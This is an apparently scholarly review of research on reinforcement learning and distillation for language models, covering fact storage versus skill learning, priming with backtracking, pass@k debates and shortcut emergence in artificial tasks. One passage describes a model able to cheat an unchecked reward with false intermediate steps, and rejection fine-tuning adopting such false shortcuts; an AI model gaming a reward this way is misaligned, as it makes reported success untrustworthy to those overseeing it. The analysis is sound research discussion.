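If scarce information were the only problem, a model that received detailed feedback on its own rollouts should learn facts easily. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tests this, though without training on rewards. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a rollout. At each token, a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from text it wrote itself, but it gets a full set of target probabilities at each token instead of one score at the end.

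Tang and Yang used 25 random tables as facts. Each table assigns a digit to every pair of digits, so it has 100 entries. Answering a question means applying one table to two four-digit numbers, position by position, which takes four lookups. No rule connects the entries, so a model must have memorized them to answer.

The skill was working through a branching calculation. In a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where each ∘ stands for a table, every step uses the previous step's result. In a tree such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to finish one branch, work out the other, and then go back for the first result. The tests used seven operations on eight numbers.

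The students were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo3-7B. Tang and Yang first taught each student 20 of the tables and how to work through chains. They then made four teachers from each student. One teacher also learned the other five tables, one learned trees, one learned both, and one learned nothing more. The trained teachers scored between 97% and 100% on what they had learned. Each teacher then trained a fresh copy of the original student. The table gives averages over the four models.

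| What the teacher had learned | Test for the student | Correct | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Trees of unseen shapes, using familiar tables | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| Five new tables | One step with a new table | 13.12% | 15.74% |
| Five new tables | Seven-step chains of new tables | 0.54% | 2.58% |

Students of the teacher that had learned nothing more scored 0.72% on the unseen trees and 0.03% on single steps with new tables. Students of the teacher that had learned both the trees and the tables picked up the trees but did not reliably recall the tables.

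The difference is large, but the paper's title overstates it. An answer counts as correct only if all four digits are right. If errors fall independently, a student that gets 60% of digits right will get only 13% of answers right, while guessing would get 10% of digits right. In an example from Qwen3-4B, the student wrote 0135 where the answer was 8135. So the students did learn a fair number of table entries. The 0.54% on chains adds little evidence, because a student that gets each step right 13% of the time would almost never get seven in a row. The tree tests avoided this problem by using tables that the students already knew. "Unseen" here means only new tree shapes in the same notation, which are much closer to the training task than a new environment would be.

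To find out why the facts did not transfer, Tang and Yang varied how training measures the difference between student and teacher. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the direction of the comparison. With S for the student's probability of a token and T for the teacher's, summed over all possible next tokens:

reverse KL = Σ S · log(S ÷ T)

forward KL = Σ T · log(T ÷ S)

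Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability of writing it, while forward KL uses the teacher's probability. On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL, as Tang and Yang did in their main experiment.

Suppose the right digit is 8. The teacher gives 8 a probability of 99.1% and each other digit 0.1%, while the student gives 8 only 0.1% and each other digit 11.1%. Training changes the score that the student converts into the probability of 8. Forward KL pushes this score up with a strength of 0.99. Reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of only 0.012, about 85 times less, because it multiplies the push by the student's 0.1% probability for 8. Reverse KL also penalizes the nine wrong digits, but equally, so lowering one mostly raises the others.

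This fits Tang and Yang's explanation that the student receives almost no penalty for leaving out an answer it never considers. But the explanation works only if the student has nearly ruled out the right digit. If the student is just guessing and gives 8 a 10% chance, the same arithmetic gives pushes of 0.89 and 0.62, which is not much of a difference.

Switching from reverse to forward KL greatly improved scores on facts. On single steps with new tables, Qwen3-4B rose from 10.95% to 54.10% and Gemma-2-2B from 32.95% to 94.10%. Results were almost the same when the training text came from the teacher instead of the student. The direction hardly mattered for trees, where Qwen3-4B scored 76.8% with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. However, training on the student's own rollouts made correct tree calculations more probable in both models. ToDi, which mixes the two directions token by token,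 beat both on Qwen3-4B, with 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on trees.

In these comparisons the student had the same teacher and the same amount of detailed feedback, yet it learned far fewer facts with one measure than with the other. So scarce reward information can't fully explain why on-policy methods store facts poorly. A method can also fail because it multiplies each correction by the student's own probability of producing the right token. Reinforcement learning has both problems, since it gets only a few bits per rollout and its push on a behavior is proportional to how often the model already shows it. We can't tell from the distillation results how much each problem contributes when training uses rewards.

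Tang and Yang also found that the weight updates for facts and for trees pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities of 0.004 to 0.046, where 1 would mean the same direction. In Qwen3-4B, the updates for facts were largest in the final layers, while those for trees were largest in the early and middle layers. This is some evidence that the two kinds of learning are physically distinct, at least in these artificial tasks.

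A test with real questions gave a similar but weaker result. Tang and Yang trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a teacher that had memorized 809 questions and answers about events in 2026. The teacher scored 84.55% on them, but the student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. A second teacher, trained on competition mathematics, raised another copy's score on 201 problems from 17.41% to 23.88%. That is a gain of 13 problems, but each condition had only one training run, and the teacher of facts had also raised the math score by 4 problems even though it was not good at math. The facts clearly did not transfer, but the improvement in reasoning is less certain.

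### Reaching facts the model already has

Training with rewards can still raise scores on factual questions, because models often fail to produce facts they have stored. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish failures to recall a fact from failures to store it. They took questions about people, places and creative works from the PopQA dataset and counted how often each question's subject and answer appear near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text.

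They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions that it had answered wrongly three times and whose subject and answer never appeared together. They tested it on 208 questions that it had also answered wrongly three times, but whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The model had probably seen these facts in pretraining but couldn't produce them. The training questions asked for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while the test questions asked for other things, such as composers, parents and capitals, so training gave the model none of the test answers.

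| Training method | Correct on the 208 test questions |
|---|---|
| SFT on the given answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| GRPO with rollouts sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with new rollouts on each pass through the data | 7.69% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled again for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO with new rollouts for every update | 10.1% |

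The test questions were selected so that the model scored 0% before training. How recently the model had generated the text it learned from mattered most. Iterated rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own fresh correct answers, did about as well as GRPO, with a difference of 0.48 points (95% interval −3.85 to +4.81). On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO reached 7.05% and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached 0.64%.

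These are small numbers, since 10.1% of 208 questions is 21. Twenty-five of the questions asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, which a model has a fair chance of guessing. The reward also accepted any response that contained the right answer, which could encourage a model to mention several candidates. Dolma is only a stand-in for the Qwen models' training text. The comparison between fresh and old rollouts is more convincing than the size of the gain.

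Zhang and colleagues think the model learns to find the fact it needs by recalling related facts that lead to it. To find the meaning of a medical code such as 57.95, a model can first recall which chapter the code belongs to, then the group of procedures, then the procedure itself. They tested this by prompting ordinary chat models to recall such a hierarchy before answering. On a multiple-choice test of medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3, a chat model without the same reasoning training, by 23.7 points when both answered directly. With the structured prompt, V3 rose from 54.1% to 71.7% and the gap shrank to 7.5 points. The prompt also eliminated a 26.8-point gap between the two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1.

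The prompt contained no facts about the codes, so V3 must have had much of the relevant knowledge already. But the prompt also included an instruction to consider each of the four options in turn, and some of the gain may have come from ruling out wrong ones. These released models also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning. Training a model to copy a reasoning model's text seems to work less well. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B did worse than the ordinary chat version and often imitated self-correction without giving up its first guess.

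### Recall without written reasoning

If better access to facts always came from writing out related facts first, the improvement should disappear when the model may write only the answer. Yang, Zang and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train three chat models to answer factual questions directly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged correctness. They removed any test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. The largest gains came on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

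| Accuracy on Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.15% | 22.79% | 21.42% |
| SFT | 29.45% | 25.39% | 23.67% |
| Iterated rejection sampling | 36.70% | 25.33% | 27.03% |
| GRPO | 46.39% | 36.91% | 34.12% |

GRPO raised accuracy by about 27% of its starting value, averaged over four sets of questions and the three models. Training on one set also improved accuracy on others, except where SimpleQA, which is very difficult, was involved. Asking the untrained models to reason step by step helped less than GRPO did, and not consistently.

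The models are unlikely to have improved only by learning what sort of answer the questions call for, such as a full name or a year. SFT on the same training questions should have taught them that too, and it barely helped. Lenient grading is also an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 200 answers, and the two agreed on 92%. The judge never accepted an answer that the humans had rejected.

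The models seem to have contained the facts before training, and training mostly made them more likely to give the right answers. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions that a model at first got wrong, GRPO fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the samples, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. The trained models often did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained models did in 16 or 32, but the gap was much smaller with 256 attempts.

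The most useful training questions were those whose right answer had never appeared in the 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, and training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually answered correctly produced 31%. A right answer that is missing from 128 samples can still appear during the much larger number of rollouts in training, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly because it is rare. But on SimpleQA, where the models began at about 4% to 5%, none gained more than a point and two got slightly worse.

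The two studies of recall differ on whether learning from failures helps. Zhang and colleagues found GRPO and iterated rejection sampling about equal, while in this one GRPO was clearly better on Natural Questions with all three models. GRPO makes wrong answers less likely instead of just discarding them, as rejection sampling does, and this may matter more when the model has to answer immediately and can't reconsider. The small test set in the first study may also have hidden a real difference. In either case, the negative advantages that prevented models from learning new function names did no visible harm when the facts were already in the model.

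### Is better access a habit?

The habit of recalling a fact by first writing out related ones probably transfers between domains. Starting with the general category and narrowing it down makes sense for medical codes, patents and capitals alike, and a prompt can supply this procedure without supplying any facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that written reasoning increased the share of factual questions that models answered correctly at least once in k attempts, for every model and question set tested. Less capable models gained more.

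Models do not always reason well on their own when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics, presumably because earlier training had already taught them to reason about math problems. Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning on a set of trivia questions. Performance rose by 9.9% on that set, by 4.2% on Natural Questions and by 0.6% on SimpleQA, so only part of the gain carried over. Ma and Hewitt did not distinguish better access to facts the models already knew from learning new facts that the sets might share.

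Improvement in direct recall is harder to classify as a habit or as knowledge. The models that Yang and colleagues trained wrote no intermediate steps, so they had no visible procedure to repeat in other tasks. But they also improved on facts and question sets they had not trained on, so the improvement wasn't a collection of new facts either. Training may have changed how the models generally choose between candidate answers, which would act like a habit, but nobody has yet identified what that change is.

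How an agent can come to use a fact depends on whether the fact is missing or only hard to recall. If the agent met the link between rainy weather and "waterproof" in pretraining, outcome reward may help it produce the word at the right moment. If the fact concerns a company's private database, the agent will have to look it up, or developers will have to teach it another way, such as SFT on documents about the domain before reinforcement learning begins.

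## Which habits must exist before training, and which training can assemble

Reward can't strengthen a habit that never appears in a rollout, so a model may need some habits before reinforcement learning starts. Others might form during training if the model already has their parts.

### Two models and a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They chose Countdown because it takes a lot of searching and little mathematical knowledge, so missing domain facts are unlikely to explain a failure.

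One way to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A player might first try 30 − 25 + 3 + 4 and find that it makes 12, not 32 (verification). The player then gives up on adding the 4 (backtracking), works back from 32 by noticing that it is 8 × 4 (backward chaining), and tries to make 8 from the other three numbers (subgoal setting).

Both models trained for the same 250 steps with PPO, which is similar to GRPO but compares each rollout with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. Both started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% correct, while Llama reached about 30%.

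Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the four habits in the responses. Qwen verified and backtracked more as its performance improved, while Llama did little of either throughout. Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times its size, which still rarely backtracked.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. The model was presumably still comparing each result with the target, but a count of explicit checks would not include these comparisons.

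### Giving Llama the habits

Qwen and Llama differ in much more than these habits, so comparing them can't show what caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly. Before reinforcement learning, they used a short round of supervised fine-tuning, called priming, on examples of chosen habits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples by solving Countdown puzzles under instructions to use some habits and avoid the others. There were five sets of 1,000 training examples. One set showed backtracking alone, three paired it with one other habit each, and one showed all four habits.

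After being primed with these sets of examples, Llama improved about as much as Qwen did under the same reinforcement learning. When the examples contained all four habits, training made backtracking and verification more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. But those two survived when the examples had paired them only with backtracking. Whether a habit survives training seems to depend partly on which other habits the model can use instead.

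Several control sets of examples tested other explanations. One had empty reasoning, and another had meaningless filler as long as the reasoning in the all-habits set. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with both, so practice at writing longer responses was not enough. The empty examples also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits. Another set contained only incorrect solutions from Claude that used all four habits. Llama did just as well after priming on these as on correct solutions.

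This is good evidence that Llama learned something from the steps in the examples and not from their answers, but it is weaker evidence about particular habits. All five sets included backtracking, so none tested verification or subgoal setting without it. The filler also contained no reasoning, so Llama may have benefited from other features of Claude's writing, such as keeping track of which numbers remain. Claude's ordinary step-by-step arithmetic without the four habits would have been a fairer control.

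In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B to search mathematical web pages for the four habits, and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon even there. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one from pages that showed the habits and one from pages that showed hardly any, and used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both in the same format of questions, thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama trained on the set with the habits matched Qwen-2.5-3B, while Llama trained on the other set improved only a little.

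Here the same model wrote both sets, which were equal in size and format. The habits also had to carry over from web mathematics to Countdown, a number puzzle, whereas the priming examples were already Countdown puzzles. However, the instructions for rewriting the first set asked for the habits, and pages that show backtracking may also contain harder or more fully worked problems.

### Priming without a stronger model

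If a stronger model writes the priming examples, a weaker model trained on them may pick up some of the stronger model's competence along with the habits. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using search programs to generate the examples. The researchers varied the number of backtracks, each a wrong turn followed by a return to the last valid position. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy on Countdown, Sudoku and ARC-1D, a puzzle about transforming a row of cells.

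| Backtracks in each example | ARC-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

On Countdown, adding one backtrack to each example raised one Qwen model's final score by 31 points, with no language model as teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct also did best with one backtrack, gaining 21 and 25 points. Both Qwen models scored lower with three backtracks than with none, and on ARC-1D every model did best with none. So the right amount of a habit depends on the task.

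The two scores of zero on Sudoku probably come from unstable training, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored between 20.8% and 32.1% with the same numbers of backtracks. Examples with backtracks are also longer than those without. Models learned more than backtracking from the examples. Even with examples that had no wrong turns, the 3-billion-parameter model went from 0.4% on Countdown to 38.9% after reinforcement learning.

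Without priming, reinforcement learning failed on Sudoku, and the reward stayed at about 0.1. The scoring rule gave 0.1 for the right format and 0.9 for the right answer, so the model had apparently learned the format but nothing about solving the puzzle.

A model can also supply its own priming examples. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 attempts at each question from the model they wanted to train and had the same model judge them. They kept only the judgments that agreed with the known answer. They joined several attempts and judgments with phrases such as "Let me reconsider", always ending on a correct attempt. They tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Compared with other starting points, models primed this way scored lower before reinforcement learning but generalized better to harder versions of the task afterwards.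 They also lost less ability on unrelated tasks than models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

These models could already attempt a problem and judge an attempt. Priming taught them to do one after the other, with only the answer key as outside help. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also needed a round of supervised fine-tuning, because its base models could not backtrack meaningfully. There, examples that joined arbitrary wrong attempts to a right one were harder for the model to learn than examples that followed a search tree, so how the attempts are combined may matter.

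### Four habits for searching the web

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, tried priming on agents that answer questions by searching the web. To find useful habits, they collected 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly. Gemini compared the two rollouts for each question and described what had made the difference, and a larger Gemini model merged the descriptions into four habits:

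- checking information against several sources
- judging which sources are reliable when they conflict
- changing the search in response to earlier results
- noticing and correcting mistakes

This procedure can't separate habits that lead to success from habits that are merely typical of Gemini, because Gemini wrote every successful rollout and Qwen every failed one. Jin and colleagues also compared four models on three sets of web questions and found that those that showed the habits more often scored higher, but the models can differ in many other ways.

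The priming experiment is more informative. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce ten rollouts for each of a large set of questions and selected those that showed all four habits. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on these rollouts, then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding only correct final answers. For comparison, they made other selections from the same collection. Each selection contained about 20,000 individual steps. The scores are averages over the three sets of web questions.

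| Rollouts used for priming | Correct answers in them | Steps per rollout | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct RL) | – | – | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random selection | 40.0% | 4.6 | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers | 100% | 3.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four habits | 49.8% | 6.8 | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four habits, wrong answers | 0% | 7.6 | 9.3 | 23.5 |
| All four habits, correct answers | 100% | 5.9 | 11.3 | 23.6 |

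As with Countdown, priming on wrong answers worked as well as priming on right ones. The primed models didn't have the highest scores before reinforcement learning, so developers who choose a starting point by its score could pick the wrong one. Jin and colleagues also primed a model on 10,000 steps from rollouts selected only because they showed the habit of checking information. It finished at 17.4, while a model primed on the same number of steps showing all four habits finished at 19.7.

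More than half of the 8.4-point gain over direct RL also appeared with randomly selected rollouts. That part could come from anything Gemini did well, including the habits, which were already fairly common in the random selection. The remaining lead over rollouts with correct answers is 2.3 points, and I would not put much weight on it. The set with a mix of right and wrong answers scored below both the all-wrong and the all-correct set, so chance alone can probably shift a score by a point or more.

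Length is another possible explanation. Rollouts with all four habits averaged 6.8 steps, while those selected for correct answers averaged 3.9. No control used equally long rollouts that lacked the habits. An agent that learns to keep searching will find more information even if it judges sources no better. The rollouts with wrong answers were longer still, at 7.6 steps, so extra persistence might have made up for any harm from copying failures.

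Learning the format of the search commands is a less likely explanation. The model without priming mastered the format within 20 steps of reinforcement learning (RL), and the primed model's format errors were less predictable. Direct RL didn't produce the habits by itself, since most of them became rarer.

In one of the successful rollouts that Jin and colleagues reproduce, the question concerns a trial on acne patients, but the passages marked as checking and judging sources discuss an article by someone named Greetham and a government database of aquatic species. The researchers may have inserted these passages as illustrations. If the model wrote them, it was repeating phrases from its priming examples where they made no sense.

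Priming also helped Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 19.9 on the web questions, compared with 14.5 after direct RL. On seven sets of questions that mostly require combining several facts, the gains were smaller, from 61.7 to 65.5 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 66.4 to 70.9 for Llama. All of these tasks involve searching for an answer, so the results do not show whether an agent primed to check web sources would also check its work in a shop or a code base.

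### Does reinforcement learning only select?

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can amplify only what appears in successful rollouts. If so, perhaps it never does more than select from what the base model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

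pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. Training then raises the success rate on the first problem to 50% and lowers it on the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises to 25%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model scores much higher on an ordinary test, although it can no longer solve one of the problems.

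Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, pass@256 fell steadily as pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

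They also found that the base model could solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On the school-level GSM8K set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's responses, though they tested this on only two problems. In contrast, training a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning did raise pass@k at every k.

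One reason GRPO behaves this way is that a group in which every rollout fails produces no advantages to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find those at the edge of its ability. Then they fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, went back to GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base model, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

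The teacher's instructions called for self-reflection, several approaches and consistency checks, so these solutions supplied habits as well as mathematical content. The experiment shows that a small addition from outside can let a model learn problems it could not learn through reinforcement learning alone, but it doesn't show whether the habits or the content mattered.

### A language in which researchers can check every step

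With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contained, so it is hard to tell whether a strategy is new. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026) avoids this problem by using a small artificial language. It has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one to three longer strings. For example, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. No two letters share a string, so nd always contracts back to q.

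Researchers trained a small model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions, none of which was directed at a goal. They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to one letter. For example, the model can reduce ndiq to a by contracting nd to q, which gives qiq, then iq to s, which gives qs, and finally qs to a. The reward was 1 if the response had the right layout and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise.

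Responses were limited to 256 tokens. The easiest problems fit within that limit when solved one step at a time, but each further level of difficulty added a step, so the model could solve the harder problems only by finding a shorter solution. It could combine successive contractions, going from nds straight to a, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro. It could also make two independent contractions at once, going from ndiq straight to qs. Or it could cheat with a false step, such as turning iq into a, since the reward did not check intermediate steps.

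Before reinforcement learning, the model got 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, it solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 problems. After training on problems from only the three easiest levels, it could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The shortcuts appeared late. At first, training mostly improved single contractions. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions followed more slowly. The model kept finding new macros, but by the end it mostly reused earlier ones. Training steps in such different experiments aren't directly comparable, but this late start suggests that a habit Llama didn't develop in 250 steps on Countdown might emerge in a longer run.

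### How failed rollouts remove false steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model copies only its successful rollouts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but leveled off. It also led the model to try many shortcuts, but a large share of them were false.

The group advantages explain how GRPO can avoid this. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed. If a certain step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures, the total push on that step is

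√(n(G − n)) × (k₊ ÷ n − k₋ ÷ (G − n))

Whether GRPO makes a step more or less likely depends on whether the step is more common in successes or in failures. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and a false step appears in one success and three failures. The push is 4 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it copies the false step from the one success. Comparing successes with failures may have kept GRPO from teaching Qwen3-8B the new function names, but here it helps by removing steps that only happen to accompany success.

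### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data to find out what made the shortcuts possible. When the program that generates the data picks each step, a setting called ρ multiplies the weight of contractions. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the chance of a contraction is 1 in 4 when ρ is 1, and 4 in 7 when ρ is 4. Raising ρ makes contractions more common overall and more likely to follow one another.

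Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed shortcuts during reinforcement learning, while those with a higher ρ developed them earlier and used them more. Raising ρ both adds contractions to the pretraining data and lengthens their runs. To separate these effects, a control model was pretrained on data with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2, but in shorter runs. It behaved much like the model with ρ = 1. This suggests that a model must see contractions in sequence during pretraining, not just often, before reinforcement learning can compress them.

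This resembles the result with altered web mathematics, but it is much better controlled. It suggests that pretraining must supply loosely connected pieces of a procedure, but not necessarily the finished procedure.

### Shortcuts in a pretrained model

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless symbols, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar names, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach it what each symbol did and how to simplify one operation at a time. Next, they trained it using GRPO, with a limit of 128 tokens. One macro here is replacing A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) with A in one step, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". B ⊕ B is always false, so it can be dropped.

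The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four longer levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

Training had required two macros, and the model applied them in all 42 circuits where they fit. The variable names differed each time, so it had not just memorized strings. It also correctly used a similar macro that training had never required in 7 of 9 cases. But it never used a different kind of simplification, reducing "(X and Y) or X" to X, in the 11 circuits where that would have worked.

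The comparison with 1,024 attempts is less decisive than it looks because the attempts came from a model that had just learned to write one operation per step. That training may have made shortcuts rarer than they were in the original Qwen3-4B. The artificial-language experiment avoids this problem because its model had no earlier training.

### How weak steps add up

By selecting for steps that a model already gets right some of the time, training can assemble a procedure that the model almost never completed before. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task in 12% of attempts and has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

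The model still needs tasks on which it can earn some reward. With GRPO and groups of eight rollouts, it would learn nothing from the 20-step task at the start. On a five-step task made of the same kinds of steps, it succeeds in 3% of attempts, so about 22% of groups contain at least one success. Training on the shorter task can improve these steps, which the model can then use in longer tasks. In the artificial language, 60% of the training problems were of the easiest kind, which may have given the model its early successes.

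Agents carry out many steps, so they should show this effect more than models that answer single questions. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, it solved 77 out of 100 before GRPO and 81 after. On mathematics without a tool, it solved 84 both times.

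The paper presents this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is five questions gained and one lost, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The evidence for an advantage over supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A model fine-tuned to imitate constructed solutions to the same training questions solved only 73 questions. The GRPO-trained model solved nine that this model missed, and missed one that it solved. Fine-tuning on other examples might have worked better, though.

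In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with GRPO stayed ahead of their base models on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. But when Qwen3-4B and its trained version faced the same situation, the trained version chose the better next action in only 42.8% of cases in FrozenLake, a grid game, and 46.8% in a programming task.

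The pattern reversed when Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake just before the choice. The trained version did better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. Continuing from the same mistakes, it completed 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the base model. Training seems to have improved recovery from errors more than it improved the initial choices. Recovery takes extra turns, so the advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had few turns.

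They also measured how probable the trained agent's behavior was under the base model. Its individual actions were only slightly less probable than the base model's own, but its complete successful rollouts were far less probable under the base model than under the trained one. This is consistent with many small improvements adding up over a rollout. But the rollout measure sums differences over every word of reasoning, so small changes in style could also produce a large total.

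### What both sides can accept

Both sides can agree that reward strengthens only what appears in rollouts, and that part of a procedure can appear long before the whole does. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that the limits they found may come from a lack of multi-turn interaction. Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that training builds on pieces that pretraining supplied. The findings conflict only if a base model counts as already able to do a procedure that would take it millions of attempts to produce.

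Researchers still disagree about how often training assembles new habits in practice rather than just selecting existing ones. For mathematics problems answered in a single response, the evidence favors selection, perhaps because pretraining data already contain so many complete solutions. The clearest evidence for assembly comes from artificial tasks that require shortcuts and include easier problems to learn from. Evidence from agents also supports assembly but is more limited.

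Before training, a developer can check whether an agent already shows the parts of a habit such as recovering from errors. If the agent sometimes notices an error message and sometimes tries a different command, reinforcement learning may be able to connect the two behaviors using tasks short enough for the agent to complete occasionally. If it never or hardly ever changes course, like Llama in Countdown, priming it with a thousand examples is probably more efficient than waiting for the habit to appear.

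## Training on games and puzzles that need little domain knowledge

Tic-tac-toe has nine squares and rules that take a few lines to state, so a model that plays thousands of games learns almost nothing about algebra. If the model then scores higher on a mathematics test, it can't have done so by memorizing mathematical facts during training. Simple games are therefore a cleaner test of what transfers from reinforcement learning than the web shop is.

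When training on these games improves test scores, new facts are ruled out as the cause, but transferable habits are not the only remaining explanation. The model could have learned an interface convention that the games and tests share, such as where to put the final answer. It could also have learned to write longer responses, or to finish before it reaches a length limit. These possibilities matter most for base models, which have been pretrained but have had little practice at following instructions.

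### Self-play on three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation at the same time. Kuhn Poker has a three-card deck. Each player gets one card, the third stays hidden, and the players can check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently.

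The model played both sides, a method known as self-play. A win scored 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with no reward for individual moves. The opponent was a slightly earlier copy of the model and improved along with it, so the model kept winning about half its games. Training therefore always had both wins and losses to compare.

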